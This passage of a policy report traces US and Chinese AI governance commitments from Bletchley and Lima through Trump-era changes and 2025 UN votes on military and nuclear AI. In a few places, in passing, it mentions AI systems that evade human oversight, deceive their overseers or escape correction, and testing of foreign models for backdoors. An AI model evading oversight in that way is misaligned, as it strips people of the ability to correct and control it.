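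The meeting had no other public result. Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, a translation of the Chinese summary with commentary, judged that there was "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome". As a first exchange, the talks did roughly what the White House had announced the day before, when it said only that the two sides would exchange views. Observers have called the talks a failure, which is fair if success required an agreement.

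Washington and Beijing briefly resumed official talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but the talks later stalled, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also refers to months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

It is not clear when the two sides began negotiating the agreed sentence. On 16 November 2024, after Biden and Xi had met in Lima, a reporter suggested to Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, that the agreement must have been worked out in advance, and asked whether China had changed its position. Sullivan replied that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside" and now did, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). That places the change in the twelve months between the two meetings, but does not show that negotiators spent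 a year on the wording. Another reporter asked about China's refusal to sign the Blueprint, and Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing's decision-making.

### The Lima readouts

The commitment from Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima exists only because the two governments' readouts, their separate summaries of the meeting, agree. The leaders did not sign a joint document. The American readout is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published China's main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and later the same day a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

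| Subject | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk and safety | Need to "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Not mentioned | Need to "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | Included | Included | Included |
| Nuclear weapons | Need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Same words | Same words |
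| Other military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Take "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

Beijing accepted the language on AI risk and on military AI, and published it in English. Both appear in the spokesperson's summary, which the ministry put online about three and a half hours after the main readout. The main readout, which most newspapers would use, left both out, so a reader who compared only the first two texts would conclude that China had agreed to the nuclear sentence and dropped the rest. Whether the omission was a political choice or an effort to keep the text short, it shows the risk of reading too much into what a single Chinese readout leaves out.

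The nuclear sentence is in all three, so Beijing was content for it to be widely known. Chinese state media made the link to AI clearer than the White House did. The White House sentence does not mention AI, and only the sentences around it show why it is there. In the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, the nuclear clause is part of the sentence on AI governance. Xinhua's English version, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), reports that the presidents stressed human control, "instead of AI", over the decision.

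The American and Chinese texts also both mention that the two countries had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions. This connects the Lima meeting to the UN work of that spring and summer, though neither resolution concerns nuclear weapons. None of the three texts mentions Bletchley.

### What the nuclear sentence covers and omits

The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement before, according to the NPR report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (WUTC, 2024).

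The November text covers only the decision to launch, which is the last step in a chain. Before it, satellites and radar detect a possible attack, officers judge whether it is real, and a leader receives a set of options. Software could do much of that work. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a response within minutes, a human would have made the decision and neither government would have broken its commitment. The Blueprint's phrase "all actions" covers more of the chain. This difference may explain why Beijing declined the Blueprint in September but accepted the other text in November, although no Chinese official has said so.

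The presidents also did not define human control or say who must exercise it. They did not address orders given in advance, under which a machine might later launch weapons without a new human decision, and they did not provide for inspection or further talks. Conventional weapons come under the separate and much weaker sentence on prudence. The nuclear sentence does not address control risk in the Bletchley sense, such as a civilian model that its developers could not shut down.

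The verb "maintain" also implies that humans already have this control, so neither side had to change anything. In October 2024 the Biden administration had already forbidden its agencies to remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Sullivan acknowledged that there was no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. The argument for the statement was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI had been unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field and should begin with a basic principle and build on it.

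At Lima, Beijing promised in public for the first time to go on doing what it already did. Critics can fairly reply that such a promise is easy to make. But afterwards each government could quote the other's statement, and a Chinese or American official who proposed more automation in nuclear command would have had to explain how it fitted with what their president had said.

Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier. When a reporter asked whether there was any assurance that the new administration would carry out the agreement on AI, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." He also declined to predict further steps by China.

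### One treaty, for comparison

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international agreement on AI. Parties to the agreement must take measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States helped negotiate it and signed it in September 2024. China did not take part in the negotiations and did not sign.

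The United States has signed the convention but would become a party only by ratifying it. Until then, it need not pass laws or report on its conduct under the convention. Its one duty in the meantime is not to defeat the convention's object and purpose, which Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires of any state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law.

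The interim duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. President George W. Bush's administration did this in 2002, in a letter to the UN about the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. If an administration simply ignored the AI convention, the United States would remain a signatory with a small legal duty, whereas the promise made in Lima could lapse without formal notice.

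However, the convention is of limited help in keeping AI under human control. It requires oversight suited to the risks of each use, but it exempts national defence and lets states exclude activities that protect national security. It focuses on AI's effects on people's rights and does not deal specifically with systems that escape human correction.

### The eleven texts and Bletchley's undertakings

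Six of the texts carry both countries' names, but only two directly address human control. The Bletchley Declaration covers the risk of losing control of AI, and the Lima text covers keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The other four either refer to human oversight in general terms or do not mention it.

| Text | Date | Form | United States | China | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
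| REAIM call to action | Feb 2023 | Summit statement, military AI | Joined | Joined | Human oversight in general |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Feb 2023, revised Nov 2023 | US-drafted declaration | Author | Did not join | Ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | Summit declaration | Joined | Joined | "unintended issues of control" |
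| Resolution 78/265 | Mar 2024 | UN resolution, civilian AI | Led | Co-sponsored | "promoting human oversight" of automated decisions |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | Joined | Not invited to the session | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers' statement | Joined | Attended, did not join | "propensity to evade human oversight" |
| Resolution 78/311 | July 2024 | UN resolution, civilian AI | Co-sponsored | Led | None |
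| Council of Europe convention | Adopted May 2024, opened for signature Sept 2024 | Treaty | Signed, not ratified | Did not sign | Oversight suited to the risk |
| REAIM Blueprint | Sept 2024 | Summit statement, military AI | Joined | Attended, did not join | "human control and involvement" in nuclear use |
| Global Digital Compact | Sept 2024 | Annex to a UN pact | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Human oversight in general |
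| Lima statement | 16 Nov 2024 | Parallel readouts | Joined | Joined | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

Lima contains a principle but no programme of work, so only Bletchley has tasks whose progress anyone can follow. Bletchley uses the word "resolve" for some of these tasks and describes others only as what its agenda "will focus on". Four undertakings are concrete enough to compare with what governments did later.

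1. Public capacity to test models. The agenda includes tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes at the summit, but the declaration does not require a country to have one, so a government could rename or replace its institute and still keep this promise if the testing continued.
2. Risk-based policies. Each country is to build its own, cooperating with the others "as appropriate", and to seek more openness from the companies that develop frontier AI. The text sets no minimum, which makes a breach hard to prove unless a government abandons such policies altogether.
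3. A research network. The governments resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. The cooperation between safety institutes that ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul meets this only in part, since China was not in it.
4. Further summits. The governments resolved to keep up a global dialogue and looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which they did in Seoul. They set no schedule after that and did not promise to keep safety as the main subject.

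## January to July 2025: Washington drops the safety framing

Between January and July 2025 the second Trump administration changed US policy on AI through four documents and a speech. The documents are mainly about American companies and agencies. Only the speech was addressed to foreign governments, and in it Vice President JD Vance named none of the international texts of 2023 and 2024. One therefore has to judge the effect on those texts by how much of the work they called for continued.

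### The January orders

On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110. The revocation appears in a long list in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. In March Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House, which he would not have to do when dropping a political commitment. His letter, sent under two emergency-powers laws, was printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

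Biden had signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its firmest provision required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. Governments at Bletchley had agreed to seek "increased transparency by private actors", and this requirement was the main way Washington was doing so. The requirement ended with the order, and no federal rule replaced it in 2025.

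Agencies had already completed most of the tasks in Biden's order, as Camp and Bachman (2025) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia laboratories. The government's main guide to managing AI risk is a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its legal basis is a law that Congress passed at the end of Trump's first term, so it does not depend on Biden's order.

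Trump signed a replacement on 23 January. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "safe" appears once, in the title of Biden's order, which Trump had just revoked. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to identify anything agencies had done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it where the law allowed.

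The order of 23 January mentions no international text, and its review gives agency heads power only over the actions of agencies. A declaration by 28 countries is hardly an agency action. A broad reading could still include some international texts, because the review covers "other actions taken pursuant to" Biden's order, which had told officials to promote international frameworks on AI risk. Camp and Bachman treat the US-drafted declaration on military AI as a product of Biden's order, although Washington had presented the first version eight months before he signed it.

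The White House budget office also had to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use AI. The April 2025 versions still require agencies to test high-impact systems before use and to have people oversee them, except in national security work. The modest human oversight in the UN resolution of March 2024 therefore survived in much of the government's own use of AI.

### Vance's speech in Paris

The AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance came closest to mentioning Bletchley when he said he was there to talk about AI opportunity and not "AI safety", which had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago".

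Most of the speech was about regulation. Vance warned that too much of it could kill the AI industry, and complained about two European laws, one on online content and one on data protection. He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask who benefits. He still called for "international regulatory regimes", but wanted them to foster AI instead of strangling it.

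Another passage was about China, though he did not name it. He said that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". His examples were security cameras and 5G equipment, so he was probably warning allies about what they buy. A broader reading would also rule out the joint work on AI risk that the United States had promised in the Bletchley Declaration, which China also joined.

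Near the end Vance added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", as RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) records. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, edited by the GitHub user lmmx (2025), shows that he had just told a story about holding Lafayette's sword, which he described as dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. The comparison is about misuse, and Vance did not discuss systems that their own makers cannot stop or correct.

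As vice president, Vance was senior enough to repudiate a commitment, but in Paris he dismissed concern about AI safety without withdrawing any promise. The Bletchley Declaration also allows most of what he wanted, since it recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. His speech is harder to reconcile with the declaration's urgency. In 2023 the governments affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing AI's risks, while Vance said the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

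### The statement that Washington refused to sign

The United States did not sign the summit's closing statement. The text published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists as signatories 58 countries, including China and India, and the European Union and the African Union Commission.

The Paris statement contains very little of the substance of the earlier texts, so Washington's refusal to sign it does not look like a rejection of them. The statement commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk that the signatories undertake to keep addressing is the one to "information integrity". Much of the text is about inequality between countries, energy use, jobs and market concentration, and it contains nothing about loss of control, human oversight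 or dangerous capabilities. Washington therefore had no wording on control risk to reject, and China's signature does not show that Beijing still accepted what it had accepted in 2023.

The US government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a London defence institute, mentions wide speculation that language on diversity and inclusion was part of the problem. The Trump administration could have objected to much else in the statement. The signatories endorsed the UN's development goals, reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI, and looked forward to the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

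Refusing to sign the Paris statement did weaken the earlier texts, because its sentence praising Bletchley was Washington's easiest chance that year to say that it still supported the process. But six of the 28 countries at Bletchley are missing from the Paris list: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States. A missing signature alone is not enough to end a country's Bletchley commitments, since that would mean that Britain, the host, had ended its own.

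Britain's refusal is the best test because its ministers explained it. Two weeks later, in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Vallance (2025) said that the government agreed with much of the statement but had found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it and too little on the "harder questions around national security". He also said that Britain would be "an active and eager participant" in all future summits in the series. Twycross (2025), another minister, gave the same two reasons in a letter that July.

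Not everyone found this convincing. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, as saying it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. When Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove, Vallance offered to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Some people suspected that London was following Washington, but Downing Street denied it, saying "This isn't about the US", as quoted in The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025).

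A government could refuse to sign the Paris text and still be committed to Bletchley, and Britain publicly said it was, whatever its real motive for refusing. Washington gave no such assurance. Its silence is slightly stronger evidence of a change than its failure to sign, but silence at most leaves a commitment dormant rather than withdrawn.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute was the most practical American product of the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department's May 2024 strategy gave it two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. It covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a summary by the American standards body ANSI. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic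 to test their models.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The duties listed in the statement depart less from the institute's earlier work than that remark suggests. CAISI stayed inside NIST and was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and write guidelines on the security of AI systems.

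| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in its field | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons |
| Testing of US models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Foreign models | Not a main task | Tests of adversaries' systems for backdoors and covert behaviour |
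| International role | Shared work on safety with partner countries | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, and US dominance of standards |
| Budget | About $10 million at the start | $10–11 million in fiscal 2026, with $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 |

CAISI's list does not include control risk. The words "such as" leave room for it, and a centre that tests for cyberattack skills will learn something about how a model behaves when nobody is directing it. But officials who wanted to cut such work could point to the word "demonstrable", because the dangers that had most concerned governments at Bletchley were "hard to predict". Lutnick's statement mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' AI systems, whereas the Seoul ministers had worried about any advanced model that might deceive the people overseeing it.

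The international role changed most. The institute was meant to cooperate with its foreign counterparts on safety, while CAISI was to represent US interests against foreign rules. A centre can do both, but opposing foreign rules makes it harder to start talks on common thresholds for severe risk.

Testing continued. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described recent joint work with CAISI, and the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

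The budget also supports the view that Washington wanted to keep the capacity. Congress set aside $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for AI work at NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House ask for full funding. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. A later request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million but cut NIST as a whole by more than a quarter, not counting projects that Congress had added, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

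The administration asked to more than double the money for testing, so it had not lost interest in it. But the slide lists faster innovation, global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" as purposes before it mentions tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. $28 million is also a small sum for examining the products of companies that spend billions on a single generation of models.

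The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. That is a serious loss for other governments, which can't learn from unpublished test results.

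### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered, under the title "Winning the AI Race". The law firm Skadden summed it up as deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls (*White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025). Two parts of the plan differ in their approach to the earlier texts.

In the plan's section on diplomacy, the administration complains that the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and other bodies have produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards. This conflicts with the Bletchley declaration, in which governments noted "the relevance of cooperation" on "common principles and codes of conduct". But the administration proposes to argue inside these bodies for rules that favour innovation and counter authoritarian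 influence, so American diplomats would have to keep attending.

The plan's technical part is much closer to Bletchley. The administration accepts that experts understand the inner workings of frontier AI poorly and often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The Bletchley governments had written almost the same thing, that capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". But they worried about "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whereas the administration worries mainly that the armed forces cannot rely on systems they do not understand.

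The plan recommends a research programme on this problem under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control of AI systems, and resistance to attack. The administration thus put control on its research agenda seven weeks after Lutnick left it off CAISI's list of risks. The plan also directs CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction.

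These are recommendations, and agencies need people and money to carry them out. The think tank IFP argues that the job the plan gives CAISI, keeping the government informed about what frontier models can do, "largely doesn't exist" at present. Briefings are rare because there are too few experts to give them. CAISI was looking for outside experts to help it deliver the plan, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

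### Formal withdrawals

None of the documents that set the new policy between January and July 2025 withdraws the United States from any of the eleven texts of 2023 and 2024. The two January orders deal with domestic measures, Vance rejected a conference title, Lutnick's statement concerns one agency, and the action plan covers what American diplomats should argue for.

Except for the Council of Europe's convention, none of the eleven texts has a formal exit for Washington to use.

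For the same reason, Trump's January 2026 order telling departments to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them connected with the United Nations, did not withdraw the United States from the Bletchley Declaration. A state can resign its seat in an organisation, stop its payments or withdraw its staff, but the Declaration has no secretariat, budget or members' seats. A General Assembly resolution also stays adopted whichever UN bodies a country later leaves. Such an order can weaken the forums in which governments discuss AI, but it does not retract what the United States has already said.

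The UK government last updated its online copy of the declaration on 13 February 2025, two days after the Paris summit ended, and left the United States on the list. Britain had also declined to sign the summit's statement, so it was unlikely to remove another country for doing the same.

### US rules on human control of nuclear use

According to Camp and Bachman, the new administration had not indicated by April 2025 whether it would continue AI talks with Beijing. They suggested a dialogue on military AI that would build on the Lima statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons. They describe the statement as an agreement "to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems", which is broader than its wording. The statement was dormant at that point, but American law and military policy contained rules on the same subject that did not depend on it.

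The most secure of these is in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Congress made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Trump's January orders could not revoke the provision because it is in a statute. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty, and it covers carrying out the president's order, whereas the two presidents in Lima spoke about the decision to give it.

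The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, also stayed in force in 2025. For weapons that select or engage targets by themselves, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not mention the president's decision or require a person to approve every strike.

Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its accompanying framework go furthest. They forbid agencies to use AI to remove people from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the ban to the analysis a president receives before deciding, which the Lima sentence does not cover.

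This strongest rule was also the most vulnerable to the change of government. The revocation order of 20 January required the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days and recommend which to rescind. The order of 23 January added a review of everything done under Biden's AI order, and Camp and Bachman say that includes the memorandum. Neither order revoked the memorandum outright, but in April Camp and Bachman were unsure whether agencies would finish the tasks it had set, including a strategy for international norms on AI.

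In the spring of 2025, the president could have removed the most detailed rule with a signature, but removing the less exact one in the statute would have taken an act of Congress. No American official had argued for giving AI the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the administration had no obvious reason to change the rule. It could therefore have restated the Lima sentence while giving up little, as the earlier history of such promises suggests.

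### A change of vocabulary or a change of policy

Good evidence supports the view that Washington mainly changed its vocabulary. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an American advocacy group, described CAISI as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would remain central. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and few would say that it was repudiating Bletchley. On this view, Trump's officials had come to associate "safety" with censorship and Democratic regulation, so they renamed the institute but kept its work. The larger budget request and the plan's research on control are consistent with this interpretation.

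The opposite case rests on what officials are now supposed to do. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, argued that the new name marked a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Companies no longer had to share their test results, and the American testing body had orders to resist foreign regulation. The government had also replaced its stated aim of safe AI with dominance, which other countries can't share. In 2024, a developer that found signs that its model was evading oversight might have had to report them under a federal AI order, but in 2025 no such order required it to tell anyone.

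The second case is stronger on regulation and international cooperation, while the first is stronger on testing for misuse. Neither is clearly stronger on control risk. The administration wanted research on control risk but did not include it among the dangers that CAISI must test for, so the research could easily be continued or dropped.

Bletchley's domestic undertakings had fared as follows by the end of 2025.

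| Undertaking in the declaration | Position at the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public capacity to test frontier models | CAISI tested US and Chinese models, with a similar budget | Kept, under a new name |
| Metrics and tools for safety testing | Work continued, with a focus on security and weapons risks | Changed |
| Scientific research on the risks | Recommended in the action plan, including research on control | Kept, but mostly still a plan |
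| Risk-based policies to ensure safety | Rules for agencies' own use of AI, voluntary testing for companies | Changed |
| More transparency from frontier developers | The federal reporting duty ended in January | Dropped |

The declaration lets each country choose its own policies, so Washington could defend most of these changes as differences in "national circumstances", but it would have trouble defending its changes on transparency that way. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. Three months later, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called Biden's AI order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy.

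## August 2025 to February 2026: Washington's votes at the UN and choices at AI summits

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told American diplomats to argue in international bodies against burdensome AI rules. Over the next seven months, they let one UN General Assembly text on AI pass and voted against four others. At two AI summits in the same period, they declined to endorse one statement and endorsed the other.

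### Consensus in August, objection in September

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. It set up two bodies that governments had agreed on a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the risks, opportunities and impact of AI, and governments discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither body can make rules.

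Washington probably let the AI text pass without formal objection. The American delegation was certainly following the Assembly's business that morning, because it asked for a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and then cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It did not ask for a vote on the AI text. A state can also let a text pass and formally disassociate itself from it, meaning it does not accept some or all of the content. The UN's summary mentions no American disassociation, though a press summary could miss one.

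Four weeks later, on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He wanted sovereign nations to decide for themselves. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that at the same session the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, argued that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions. Guterres was defending people's control over machines, while Kratsios was opposing international officials' control over countries and companies, so a government could agree with both.

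The administration was still open to some role for the UN in AI. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would develop an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part.

### The resolution on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, hosts of the first two REAIM summits on military AI, brought a resolution on the subject to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee approved it in November, by 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions according to Klare. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament group, lists 163 in favour, with the same numbers against and abstaining. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions.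 The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names those against as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China almost certainly voted in favour, since it was not among those against or abstaining.

The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. The new one mainly called for a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026, where states could exchange views on a report by the secretary-general. The UN's disarmament office would then write a summary.

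The United States' *Explanation of vote* said that Washington would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegation feared that the resolution might be a first step towards a global regime with central control over the technology and over American "warfighters". Three days of informal talks are far from such a regime, and the delegation spoke only of a risk. But UN processes often begin with an exchange of views and end with governments negotiating rules, so the worry had some basis.

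The delegation's objection was to the venue. It thanked the sponsors for consulting it and said that it would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". It also claimed that the American armed forces had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for military AI. It did not withdraw any of Washington's promises about human judgment over the use of force.

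The same day, the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States voted against it and China abstained. This resolution came closer to binding law, since the Assembly asked states to finish the elements of a possible legal instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

### Resolution 80/23 and the Lima sentence

The third vote of 1 December concerned AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. These are the sensors, networks and procedures through which a government detects an attack, decides what to do and sends orders to its forces. The Assembly had never passed a resolution on AI in these systems. Mexico had begun consultations in July. Its delegate introduced the draft on 30 October and stressed that the resolution would create no new body and cost nothing, according to the machine-generated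 transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The committee approved the draft the next day by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. The nine countries that voted against it were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China abstained.

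The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the affirmation Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima on 16 November 2024, that the United States and China would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and urges other states to make similar declarations. Its next paragraph quotes a broader commitment by France and Britain. None of these four governments voted for the resolution.

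France explained its vote and those of Britain and the United States on behalf of all three. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025) has its own sentence on human control, so there are three texts to compare.

| Point | Lima sentence, Nov 2024 | Resolution 80/23, Dec 2025 | Joint explanation, Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | China and the United States | The General Assembly | France, Britain and the United States |
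| Force | Affirms a need | "Demands" | "Reiterate" a commitment |
| What humans control | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| Kind of control | "human control" | "human control and oversight" | "human control and involvement" |
| Publication | None | National policies and doctrines that spell out the principle | None |
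| Follow-up | None | Common understandings, confidence-building measures and an agenda item in 2026 | None |
| Disarmament | Not mentioned | Applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned in this sentence |

The resolution's preamble quotes the Lima sentence, but the Assembly asked for much more. The two presidents addressed only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Assembly also covered the systems around that decision. It asked nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish doctrines under which AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

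Like Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, the joint explanation covers steps before and after the decision. But its commitment applies only to "critical" actions, and each government judges for itself which ones those are. A government might decide that sorting satellite images is not critical, whereas the Assembly made no exception for non-critical actions.

### The American no

The three governments' one stated reason for opposing the resolution was that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence they restated their "long-standing commitment" to human control. Three days later the American delegate referred the committee to this joint statement for the US position, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), so the statement represented Washington's own position as well as France's.

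By the end of October 2025, the Trump administration had therefore renewed the substance of the Lima commitment, in stronger words than Biden and Xi had used. It did so while explaining its vote against a resolution that quoted them, and it did not mention Lima or China. France, Britain and the United States had already used the same wording in a joint paper for the 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is close to the nuclear pledge that GZERO Media quoted from the 2024 REAIM Blueprint. An official in Beijing could fairly say that Washington had reaffirmed a promise to its allies but had still not repeated the one it made to China.

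Washington's stated reason does not fully explain its no vote. The resolution included a paragraph on opportunities, although it covered only AI's possible uses in disarmament, such as verification. Australia also wanted more on the opportunities, and Switzerland would have liked more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but both voted for the resolution. Japan had the same concern about balance as Washington and abstained.

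The British and French votes help to distinguish between the possible American motives. Neither country shared Washington's hostility to UN work on AI. They were not among the states that opposed or abstained on the military AI resolution, and both supported the UN scientific panel. They still voted no on 80/23, so a no vote did not require a Trump administration, and a Democratic president might well have voted the same way. The three countries have nuclear weapons in common, and in their joint statement they also rejected several other nuclear resolutions that day, mostly over disarmament language.

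The voting among the rest of the nuclear-armed states points the same way. All nine either opposed the resolution or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani note in an analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. They infer that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. Several of these states accepted the principle all the same:

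- India abstained. Its position is that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it thought that AI might improve command systems and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology.
- Pakistan also abstained and also held that only humans should decide. It complained that the text was too narrow, since AI tools that advise commanders create dangers outside nuclear command as well. It added that states differ in what they disclose about their systems.
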